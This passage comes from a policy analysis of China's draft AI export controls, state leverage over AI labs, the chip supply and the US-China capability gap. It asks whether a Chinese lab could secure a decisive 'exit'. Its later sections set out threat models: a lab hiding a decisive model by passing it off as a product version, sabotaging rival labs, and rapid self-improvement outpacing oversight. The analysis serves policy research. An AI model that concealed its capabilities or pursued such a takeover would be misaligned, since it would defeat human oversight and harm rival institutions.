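| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
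| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Not a technology export |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the catalogue |

Officials grant an automatic licence more or less on receipt of the application, and MOFCOM says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they file. The same treatment would cover joint research that uses foreign resources and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body that China promotes, would get further help with exports for training and shared technology. None of this is in force yet, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says only that such exports "could qualify".

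The exemption for public technology covers only what people can already download or read. A company that publishes a model's weights usually keeps the training code and data private, and those unpublished parts remain subject to the controls.

The interim register already applies to sales of technology to foreigners, to licences for its use abroad, and to cases where a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology in China. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. ChinaTalk reads the change-of-controller case as writing the Manus order into export law, so that moving a company's registration abroad would no longer help it. This reading may go too far, because the clause concerns technology in China, and Manus's code had already reached Singapore when Meta bought the company. Under the new rules, officials would have had a chance to act earlier, when the Beijing company passed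 its technology to the Singapore one. A founder would have had to register that transfer, and later perhaps obtain a licence for it, before there was any buyer.

China has a separate Export Control Law for military and dual-use items. According to Mondaq, it covers Chinese citizens and companies that supply controlled items to foreigners, and anyone who moves such items out of China. If officials put model weights under that law, an engineer could break it by giving them to a foreign colleague in Beijing.

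### Three models under the draft

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, so its core technology meets the size test. Moonshot had already published the weights, so they are exempt, and a German company can download and run them without permission from anyone in China. It can also pay Moonshot for access through the API. If it wanted Moonshot's unpublished training methods, or a private version of the model on its own servers, Moonshot would have to register the transfer now and would probably need an ordinary licence once the catalogue is final. A foreign takeover of Moonshot would also trigger registration.

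ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. In November Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release first, or whether the draft affected its timing. The Party's newspaper praised the release, so the leadership does not appear to have wanted it stopped.

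**A DeepSeek model below 2 trillion parameters.** As of October, no DeepSeek model had reached the draft's size threshold, and none was known to have reached its compute threshold. If DeepSeek's next model had 1.8 trillion parameters and used 3×10^25 operations, the ranking test would probably cover it anyway, because DeepSeek would struggle to show that the model was outside the top ten on every measure in every mainstream ranking. DeepSeek is known for low-cost training and wide use, and the draft counts both training efficiency and usage. People's Daily reports that by mid-November Chinese models had led weekly usage for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

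DeepSeek could expect an automatic licence to publish the weights, though its own release committee might still hold back a dangerous model. It would need an ordinary licence to give private weights to a foreign bank. Its October registration fits this reading of the rules, but it may also have registered out of caution, since the ranking test is hard to apply.

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model with 5 trillion parameters and 3×10^26 operations, and uses it only for its own research. The model would meet the compute and size tests, but the company would not have to register it or seek a licence, because nothing has left China. The ranking test could not apply, since nobody outside the company has tested the model. The company could also sell foreigners access through an API without a licence. Like the filing rules for chatbots, the export rules do not cover internal models.

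The rules would affect the company if it needed computing power abroad. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and using foreign data centres is one way around the shortage. Copying the weights to the company's own data centre in Malaysia would be an export. The licence might be automatic, but the company would have to tell MOFCOM what it was sending, where and for what purpose. Copying the weights to servers rented from a foreign company might not qualify for this easier procedure. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model trained abroad from the start. Its weights would never have been in China, but the code and training methods might have been, and nobody could yet say whether the finished model would pass the tests.

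An engineer could avoid the paperwork by sending the weights abroad without a licence, but once large models are in the catalogue, officials could use the September 2026 travel rules to stop that engineer from leaving China.

A company attempting a private exit could also use its model against foreign laboratories while keeping the weights in China. Agents working over the internet from servers in Hangzhou would not transfer the model abroad unless they copied it onto foreign machines. The draft bans the export of AI tools that write malicious code but leaves their use to criminal law. Export licensing is poorly suited to preventing this kind of exit, because MOFCOM would never receive an application.

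### Safety, technology and bargaining

MOFCOM presents the revision as routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main stated worry is that criminals or other hostile groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it to attack infrastructure, defence or government systems. It also says the rules will help keep AI under human control and that most AI technology can still leave China freely.

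The bans on malicious-code tools fit this explanation well, but the entry on large models does not, because a company can expect an automatic licence to publish a powerful model, which any criminal could then download. Akin's summary of the AI entries also does not mention models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The draft does ban exports of methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but under biomedicine rather than AI.

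Protection of Chinese technology better explains the rules on large models, chip design and computing clusters. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that a regularly updated catalogue stops others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), points to solar power, where Chinese companies helped create their own competitors by exporting technology and production lines. On this view, selling API access is harmless, but selling the training methods or the whole company gives away what took years to build. Publishing weights fits this explanation less well, but it brings Chinese companies foreign users, and the companies keep their training methods.

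ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing separates technology from security at all, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping tied the protection of intellectual property to national security. It considers the entries on chips and frontier models to be more about intellectual property, and those on cyber tools and training data to be more about state security.

Other commentators see the draft as a bargaining chip. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, describes it as retaliation for American chip controls, and HK01 welcomes it as a chance to match those controls. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that it would not stand still despite steadier relations with the West. The proposal came a month after China and the United States had set up a dialogue on advanced AI.

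Beijing has used other export controls this way. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Short extensions let Beijing keep threatening to reimpose the controls. Controls on AI models would give it less leverage than those on gallium, since the leading American companies do not need Chinese models and anyone can download the ones already published. They might matter more to countries that want to run cheap models on their own servers.

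If the draft controls are even partly a bargaining tool, a company's licence could depend on talks between governments. DeepSeek might meet every published condition and still wait because of a dispute over chips.

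## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Export licensing gives officials a say over transfers abroad but no information about a model that never leaves the laboratory. The other powers have different gaps. It helps to compare them by whether each lets the state see what a company is doing, stop the company, or steer it toward a goal that officials have chosen.

A company cannot secure an exit in secret if officials can see its project, or against the state's will if they can stop it. Steering matters because officials who could choose a laboratory's research goals could turn its project into a state exit. The table's last column shows which of the five things a private exit needs (computing power, money, key researchers, uninterrupted development and freedom to use the finished system) each case mainly affects.

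| Case | See | Stop | Steer | Needs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Yes, if officers know what to ask for | No | Very little, though engineers may have to help | Uninterrupted development, since a copied model is no longer a lead |
| Party organisations | Yes, through members on the staff | No | Somewhat, through appointments | Key researchers |
| Special management shares | One subsidiary's board papers | Changes of chief editor | Mostly content | Money |
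| Filing of AI services | Public models only | Public launch only | What a chatbot says | Freedom to use the system at home |
| Ant and Didi | Mostly afterwards, by investigation | Yes | Business structure and data practices | Money |
| DeepSeek | Partly, through investors and suppliers | Foreign travel, reportedly | Choice of chips, with mixed results | Computing power, money, key researchers |
| Manus | Little before the sale | Yes, by reversing the sale | No sign of it | Key researchers, money |
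| Draft export controls | Transfers abroad | Transfers that need an ordinary licence | No | Computing power and use of the system abroad |

No row has a clear yes in all three columns, but the powers can be combined. A Party member could report an unusual model, intelligence officers could then obtain its weights, and border officials could keep its engineers in the country. Someone would have to coordinate these steps, because the people involved work for different parts of the party-state.

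Computing power appears in only two rows, although it is probably the hardest of the five needs to hide. The clearest sign of the state's influence over it comes from outside the eight cases. In January 2026 Beijing asked some Chinese technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had only just cleared for sale to China. Beijing was also considering whether to make companies buy domestic chips, according to unnamed sources in Newsmax's *China Tells Tech Firms to Halt Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Because Beijing can tell several large companies to stop buying a chip, it has a strong hold over any company that needs thousands of them.

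### Discretion, appeal and pressure on people

Chinese officials mostly work with broad terms that they interpret themselves, such as the "other major interests" of the state in the intelligence law or the unnamed ranking platforms in the draft export rules. Companies get fewer procedural protections the closer a case is to national security. Alibaba received written findings and could have contested its fine, but the CAC kept its national security findings on Didi secret. The order against Manus was one sentence long and final by law. Nobody has published the rule that reportedly makes AI researchers ask permission to travel, so the researchers have no text to dispute.

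There is no record of any of these companies suing over its treatment. They may have expected to lose, or wanted the same officials' goodwill for their next product.

Officials also put pressure on individuals. The CAC fined Didi's chief executive and president personally, and the founders of Manus could not leave China while the authorities dealt with the sale. A parent company in the Cayman Islands or a headquarters in Singapore may put shares and contracts out of officials' reach, but the founder usually still has a Chinese passport and relatives in China. Such pressure works especially well on AI laboratories, because so much of their value lies in what a few people know.

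### Stopping and steering

Officials have a strong record of stopping companies from doing what they planned. They suspended Ant's listing two days before trading began, made Didi's New York listing untenable and got Meta to give up Manus. When they succeed in steering companies, they mostly do it by refusing proposals until a company offers what they want. Chatbot developers adjust their models until the CAC accepts the answers, and Ant drew up its own restructuring plan under the regulators' guidance.

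That method requires officials to recognise the right result. They can do this with a politically sensitive question or a lender's capital, but much less easily with an unsolved research problem.

The difference is probably smaller than it appears from the public record, because a cancelled share sale is widely reported, while a founder who takes a hint from an official has no reason to announce it. If Nye and Sun are right that companies now align themselves with the state before anyone orders them to, much successful steering would go unreported.

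In the documented cases, officials used these powers over content, data, finance and foreign transfer, and also over competition in Alibaba's case. They did not object in any of these cases to what a laboratory was training for its own use. They may be willing to tolerate such work, or no laboratory may yet have built anything internally that worried them. The cases are therefore better evidence of what tools the state has than of how it would react to a private exit.

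### Whether officials direct research inside private laboratories

No public case shows officials choosing the aims of a private company's internal AI research. The closest one concerns DeepSeek's chips. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's, according to three people cited by the Financial Times (summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). The company tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers, but the team still could not complete a training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept Huawei chips for inference (running the finished model), and delayed the release.

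The officials' attempt to steer DeepSeek delayed the company and did not get them what they wanted. If DeepSeek had been trying to use a lead of a few months, the delay could have mattered more than any fine.

DeepSeek has moved closer to Huawei since then. It optimised its April 2026 model to run on Huawei chips, although two people in the semiconductor industry said it had still trained the model on Nvidia's, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. Two people told The Information that, by September, Liang was telling investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. Officials may have got their way, but it is hard to tell because American export controls give DeepSeek the same reason to switch. In either case, the choice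 of chip affects how fast and how cheaply a laboratory works, while the founder still sets its research aims.

The government has also assigned companies fields of work. Between 2017 and 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 companies national AI champions, each in a particular field. Baidu got autonomous vehicles, Alibaba Cloud smart cities and Tencent medical imaging (Cheng and Lim 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*).

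None of the 15 was assigned large language models. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), Chinese leaders then thought of AI mainly as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation, and had not seen what generative AI could do. Private companies moved into the field anyway. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, which counts entries in the official registry, finds that they have dominated the development and deployment of models since 2023, while state telecoms companies and laboratories have played a secondary role. The registry is a coarse measure because DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each appear as a single entry, however many versions their developers release.

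Officials can hardly steer research towards something they haven't foreseen. This gives a private laboratory some protection while its ideas still look unpromising, but the protection weakens once the results impress people, as it did for DeepSeek after R1.

### Research that finds more company autonomy

Cheng and Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, think the usual picture of a state commanding AI companies is too simple. Their paper, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer. It draws on company charters, annual reports, procurement contracts, policy documents and a few anonymous interviews.

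The state owned an average of 6.17 per cent of the 15 champions. Ten had no state shares, and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision accounts for almost half of the total. Cheng and Lim find that the state gains influence through board seats and personal ties to founders, while private managers run the business. At iFlytek, a voice recognition company, China Mobile has a minority stake and promised not to increase it without the controlling shareholders' consent. In return, it can nominate a director to a committee that advises on strategy, major investments and research priorities but cannot decide them. This is the most formal state role in a company's research that the paper describes.

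As a regulator, the state relies heavily on money and leniency, mostly through local governments. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run commercial driverless taxis, although China had no national law on who was liable if one crashed. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. Companies also help shape the rules. In 2022 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, used his seat on the national advisory conference to propose policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars.

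The findings on the state as a buyer challenge a group of economists' argument that AI companies improve their commercial products with surveillance data from police contracts. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts. A railway police bureau required Yitu, a facial recognition company, to return and delete all the data, hand over the source code and technical documents for the custom system, and keep no copies. Cheng and Lim attribute the rise in companies' patents after such contracts to the work of adapting products to the government's specifications. One Shanghai district, for instance, wanted servers that could handle 96 video streams at once and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

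A contract shows what a company promised, not necessarily what it did, and Cheng and Lim accept that undisclosed data sharing is possible. The Yitu contract is also odd evidence for autonomy, because it left the state, not the company, with the code.

The 6.17 per cent figure deserves caution. The sample predates the current leaders, so it leaves out DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot. The figures cover parent companies or main operating units, so Alibaba Cloud and Tencent count as having no state shares, although the paper discusses the 1 per cent stakes in their groups' subsidiaries. The state owns shares in three of the champions according to the text, but five according to the table. The paper also describes the state as a non-controlling shareholder in iFlytek and Ping An, an insurance group, but according to a footnote, state-backed shareholders control both.

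The paper's examples mostly concern things the state wanted, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones and smart cities. This is a larger problem for the question of a private exit, because the examples show that companies can bargain over how to reach a shared goal but reveal much less about what happens when officials oppose a company's goal. War on the Rocks describes the freedom of AI founders as a "longer leash" that Beijing granted when the AI boom began, and argues that it did not last.

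### State money across the industry

Small direct stakes can also obscure how much an AI company depends on state money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Zerone data reported in Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026). State-backed fund managers also control most of the investment decisions. They make up just over a third of managers but run 71 per cent of the capital, according to Caixin Global's *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (2026).

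Foreign investors used to be the alternative, but their share of the money raised fell from 91 per cent in 2006 to 2 per cent in 2025 (Kwan, *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*).

These figures cover investment funds, so they do not mean that the state pays for 90 per cent of Chinese AI. Alibaba and Tencent can spend their own profits, and both also invest in younger companies. WireScreen (2026) traced the owners of five AI start-ups and found Tencent in all five and Alibaba in three. But it also found 18 government bodies that together held 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company, from the national pension fund with 7.4 per cent to a district office with 0.1 per cent. None of them appeared on the company's share register, because they had invested through other funds and partnerships.

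As with most of the state's shares in DeepSeek, these stakes may carry few votes of their own, and some of the fund managers who cast those votes may be private firms.

Kwan says state investors increasingly judge fund managers by what they contribute to policy rather than by returns, and he thinks this has turned the market into a way of channelling money to industries the government has selected. Managers also fear blame for losing state assets, so they prefer safer, later-stage companies, and an investment may need approval from several agencies. State money therefore suits a company catching up with others better than one attempting something nobody has done.

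State investment in AI may be following private enthusiasm as much as leading it. Caixin Global reports that state guidance funds, which were supposed to take risks that private investors avoided, now compete for the same popular AI companies. Wu Xiaopeng, an executive at one state fund, warned that "emotion is running ahead of evidence."

Earlier attempts to steer companies with rewards had limited effect too. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes an alliance that four central government bodies helped to set up in 2017. The alliance ran competitions for AI companies, and the winner of its 2018 medical AI contest received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Yet the largest group of the alliance's specialist AI companies, 29 per cent, sold business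 tools such as marketing and consulting software, which were not a government priority.

The average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government-linked money, and the best-performing private firms dislike it most, according to SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary of research from Stanford University. Fewer fund managers may be able to avoid state money in the future. In June 2026, after the government tightened its rules, no new private fund manager was able to register, the first such month since the registration system began 12 years earlier.

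DeepSeek could refuse outside money for almost three years because a hedge fund financed it. A new laboratory without a wealthy parent company would now find it hard to raise billions of yuan without state investors, and each investor would expect to hear how the money was spent.

### When central and local governments disagree

The state's money and permissions come from the central government and many local ones, which have different priorities. The Party judges local officials partly by economic growth and technological progress, so cities compete for AI companies with subsidies, cheap land and lenient enforcement. Central regulators have more reason to worry about security across the whole country.

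OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, illustrates the difference. In March, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures to build an industry around it. The district offered up to 10 million yuan to "one-person companies", firms with a single founder and shareholder (Fortune, 2026). The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for breakthroughs in robotics and industrial uses.

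The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that regulators and state media had spent the previous month warning about OpenClaw's security risks. Authorities had also reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies not to install it on work devices, while founders in Longgang could apply for public money to build on it. PolicyCN's *China's OpenClaw boom* finds no unified central policy and suggests that Beijing was tacitly letting local governments experiment.

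This kind of latitude lasts only as long as the central government allows it. In June 2026, for example, the State Council's Document No. 54 in effect stopped counties from launching new investment funds and moved the decisions up to cities and provinces.

A laboratory with friends in local government might get a slow inspection or a generous reading of the rules. It could rely on them much less to keep a secret, because local officials earn credit for a successful company only if their superiors hear about it. Local support can also bring supervision. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers.

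## The argument that no Chinese company could secure an exit alone

The companies in the eight cases wanted money, customers or a foreign owner. There is no sign that any of them tried to end the period of AI risk, so whether the party-state's powers would defeat a company that did try is a matter for argument. The argument that they would has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A private exit requires a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, including the American laboratories, and a Chinese company would have to build that lead mostly with chips, money and people inside China.
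2. The party-state would notice the project before the lead became decisive.
3. It would want to stop the project or take it over.
4. It could do so in time.
5. Therefore no Chinese company can secure an exit independently of the party-state.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. It could also be true for the simpler reason that no Chinese company gets far enough ahead to attempt an exit, and American export controls might contribute more to that than the Communist Party does.

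### How far Chinese companies are from the lead

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark results. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI measures the American lead by when models become public. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could grow to nine months.

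The gap looks tiny on other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months. For example, if the best model scores 150 on an index and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, a seven-month lag is about 9 points, or 6 per cent. The lag in months matters more for an exit, because it determines how long a leader can act before anyone catches up. Chinese companies are behind on either measure, and a company attempting an exit would have to be far ahead.

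Chinese companies are also further from leading than a seven-month lag suggests. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

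ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers distillation as well as buying training data a few months later for a fraction of its original price, copying published techniques, and theft. These methods help a follower keep up but not overtake. A Chinese company that caught up with the leaders would lose this advantage just when it needed to pull ahead.

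Distilling American models may also become harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

One could object that a Chinese laboratory might discover a method that needs far less computing power, as DeepSeek partly did. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find such methods first, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also tend to spread to American laboratories, but a company planning an exit would not publish its discoveries. A secret breakthrough in efficiency therefore remains possible, and it is the most likely way for a Chinese company to take the lead.

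Faster progress would not obviously help a Chinese company. Bostrom argued that a short lead becomes decisive if capabilities improve quickly enough, but American companies currently have the short lead. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the laboratories with the most chips can run the most of these systems.

To secure an exit alone, a Chinese company would also have to stop all of its domestic rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. This is a strength for the country, but it means that whichever company leads at a given time has many domestic rivals close behind.

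### Chips, and who decides which ones a company may buy

The shortage of chips is the main reason for the gap. According to an analysis of company roadmaps cited in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in readers accepting this analysis.

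Remarks that DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly made to investors in May 2026 support the argument, though. According to a leaked transcript summarised in Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and got 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic.

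Beijing limits the supply of foreign chips too. In July it told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's H200 chips, months after asking companies to halt their orders. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials allowed the chips only for training and only with public data, and wanted companies to use domestic processors for inference where they could. Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips* reports that officials were considering fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half of what companies had requested. All of these terms come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

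ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 H200 chips each. Washington had cleared each approved company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wants them to keep most of these outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Tom's Hardware compares a cluster of 10,000 H200s to those that trained models of the GPT-4 generation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and American laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

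The NDRC, which also hosts the review office that undid the sale of Manus, approves each purchase of foreign chips individually. A company that wants these chips for a large training run therefore has to tell the state how many it wants, and for what, before the run begins, though it could give a misleading reason.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent chips in other countries. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that such rentals might supply a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Since 19 November, a US rule has required the overseas data centres it covers to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with significant computing capacity on advanced American chips (Singh, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*). Martin Lau,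 the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models.

Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) think the effect of the US rule will depend on how strictly Washington enforces it and how much Chinese factories can make. Lau believes Chinese companies will rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and that the domestic industry is progressing very fast.

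A company planning an exit is unlikely to take the lead while the chip shortage lasts, and if Chinese chipmakers end the shortage, it will depend on suppliers entirely within the party-state's reach. Renting chips abroad was probably the hardest option for Chinese officials to monitor, and Washington has now restricted it.

Money is a smaller obstacle for the biggest companies. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment in the quarter to September, about as much as DeepSeek raised in its first round. Most others are much poorer. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

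### Whether officials would notice

Neither the filing rules nor the draft export controls cover internal models, so officials would have to learn of one through chip purchases, Party members on the staff, or state investors and suppliers. Together, these sources would probably reveal any very large training run.

But a company would not have to hide the run, because it could describe the model as the next version of its commercial product. That might be true until its managers decided not to release it. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all routinely train large models, so a big order for chips is not suspicious.

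The company's failure to release its best model afterwards would do more to expose it, because investors, customers and staff would wonder why. DeepSeek could cite its policy on withholding weights, but someone would have to explain this to officials and risk further questions.

Officials who notice a project might know the size of its training run, and even see test results, without grasping that the system could disable foreign laboratories. Local officials also gain from reporting a home-grown success, while an official who warns that a celebrated company has built something dangerous, or that its founder might misuse it, risks annoying superiors who have praised the company. The leadership would therefore probably hear that a model was excellent well before it heard that the model was a threat.

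However, a company can come under state control simply because its model wins praise and officials think it valuable. Reports of limits on DeepSeek's investors and staff appeared within about two months of R1's release, and there is no sign that anyone in Beijing considered R1 dangerous. But R1 was public. If nobody outside the laboratory had used a model, it would win no praise, and officials would have to rely on what employees and managers chose to tell them about it.

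Small laboratories also have fewer people who might leak information. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. But a small staff makes it harder to get ahead of Anthropic.

The premise is therefore strong if it means officials would know about a large project, but much weaker if it means they would recognise a decisive one. The argument depends on the second claim only if officials would leave a merely impressive project alone.

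### What Chinese leaders think of very advanced AI

If China's leaders thought human-level AI was far-off and unrealistic, they might see no need to interfere with a lab's internal research. Specialists disagree about how seriously Beijing takes the prospect.

Johnson (2025), in the Jamestown Foundation study *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Party has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) ever more openly since 2017. A State Council plan that year named theories of general AI as a research target. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures calling for the exploration of new paths towards AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in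 AI, and in August the State Council published its "AI+" plan for using the technology across the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson argues that Beijing does not have to choose between spreading today's AI and building something much more powerful. He thinks the leadership wants both the growth and legitimacy that come from adoption and the independence from foreign technology that comes from frontier research. His account seems to match what officials say.

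The evidence that they specifically want AGI is weaker. Most of the documents that name it come from cities, provinces and research institutes. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018, and he infers the goal of the AI+ plan from its language about agents and social transformation. The Chinese word *tongyong* is also ambiguous, since it can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Johnson cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry that discussed *tongyong* large models alongside models built for particular industries. That contrast suggests the term meant general-purpose models, such as those behind a chatbot, rather than machines that match human thinking.

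Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the opposite view in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would be enough to reach AGI, top leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The government was promoting AI adoption because it wanted economic growth that did not depend on cheap exports.

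Their case rests partly on the absence of a public programme, but a programme could be secret. It also predates the events of 2026, when American companies began withholding models because of their hacking abilities and Beijing began limiting the travel of AI researchers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions a rumour that Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest lieutenants, would take part in talks with the United States on AI. If the rumour is true, the subject has reached the top of China's security leadership.

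Beijing's handling of chips is better evidence than either side's quotations, because officials gave up computing power that Chinese laboratories badly needed. They let in only small batches of H200s, to protect domestic chipmakers. Leaders who expected human-level AI within a year or two, and believed it would decide the contest with the United States, would probably have taken every chip on offer. China's leaders seem to be preparing for a long competition in which owning the supply chain matters more than speed. This fits both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that there is no race and Johnson's view that independence is central to the strategy.

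The argument's third premise doesn't depend on who is right. A private exit would require a company to stop laboratories in California as well as Hangzhou, probably by hacking or sabotaging them. The US government would see an attack from Chinese territory and might well retaliate against China. Whatever its views on superintelligence, any government would want to prevent a company from starting such a conflict.

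Leaders' beliefs matter more for when they act. Sceptical leaders might treat the company as a talented firm with a promising product until very late, while leaders who shared the company's expectations would want control of its project from the start.

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures against a laboratory:

- One laboratory or model becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance.
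- There is a major safety or political incident, such as serious cyber misuse.
- China faces war, an acute crisis or sanctions that threaten its supply of computing power.
- American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power, for example because laboratories use foreign data centres.

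A company that attempted an exit against the state's wishes would meet the first condition. Even then, according to the article, officials would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access to models, controlled allocation of chips and direct instructions, and would seize the company only if these failed.

Officials have a reason not to take over leading laboratories, which need talented people and freedom to experiment. A state that took one over could lose its best researchers and slow its work. The Diplomat (2024) described Beijing's approach to AI development as fairly hands-off and predicted that this could change as the technology's power became clearer. The approach has since changed roughly as predicted, which suggests that officials become less reluctant to interfere as a laboratory becomes more important.

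Officials can also benefit from a laboratory's work without its cooperation. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the military, while Anthropic writes that the military buys systems that use DeepSeek's models. Both can be true because anyone may build on a model whose weights are public. But an exit would rely on a system the company had kept private, so the state could obtain it only by dealing with the company.

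### Whether officials could act in time

Since a punishment like Didi's would come too late, officials would have to act before the company used its system. Once alarmed, they could cut off the electricity to a data centre or detain its managers within hours, while training, testing and preparing a decisive system would probably take months. The premise is weakest if a system goes from impressive to decisive very suddenly, perhaps because it has begun to improve itself. If that happened over a weekend, even officials who had watched the laboratory closely might act too late, and the company's own managers might barely have time to understand what they had. Whether this can happen depends on how AI develops, and no Chinese law could prevent it without stopping the research.

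### Four cases the argument may miss

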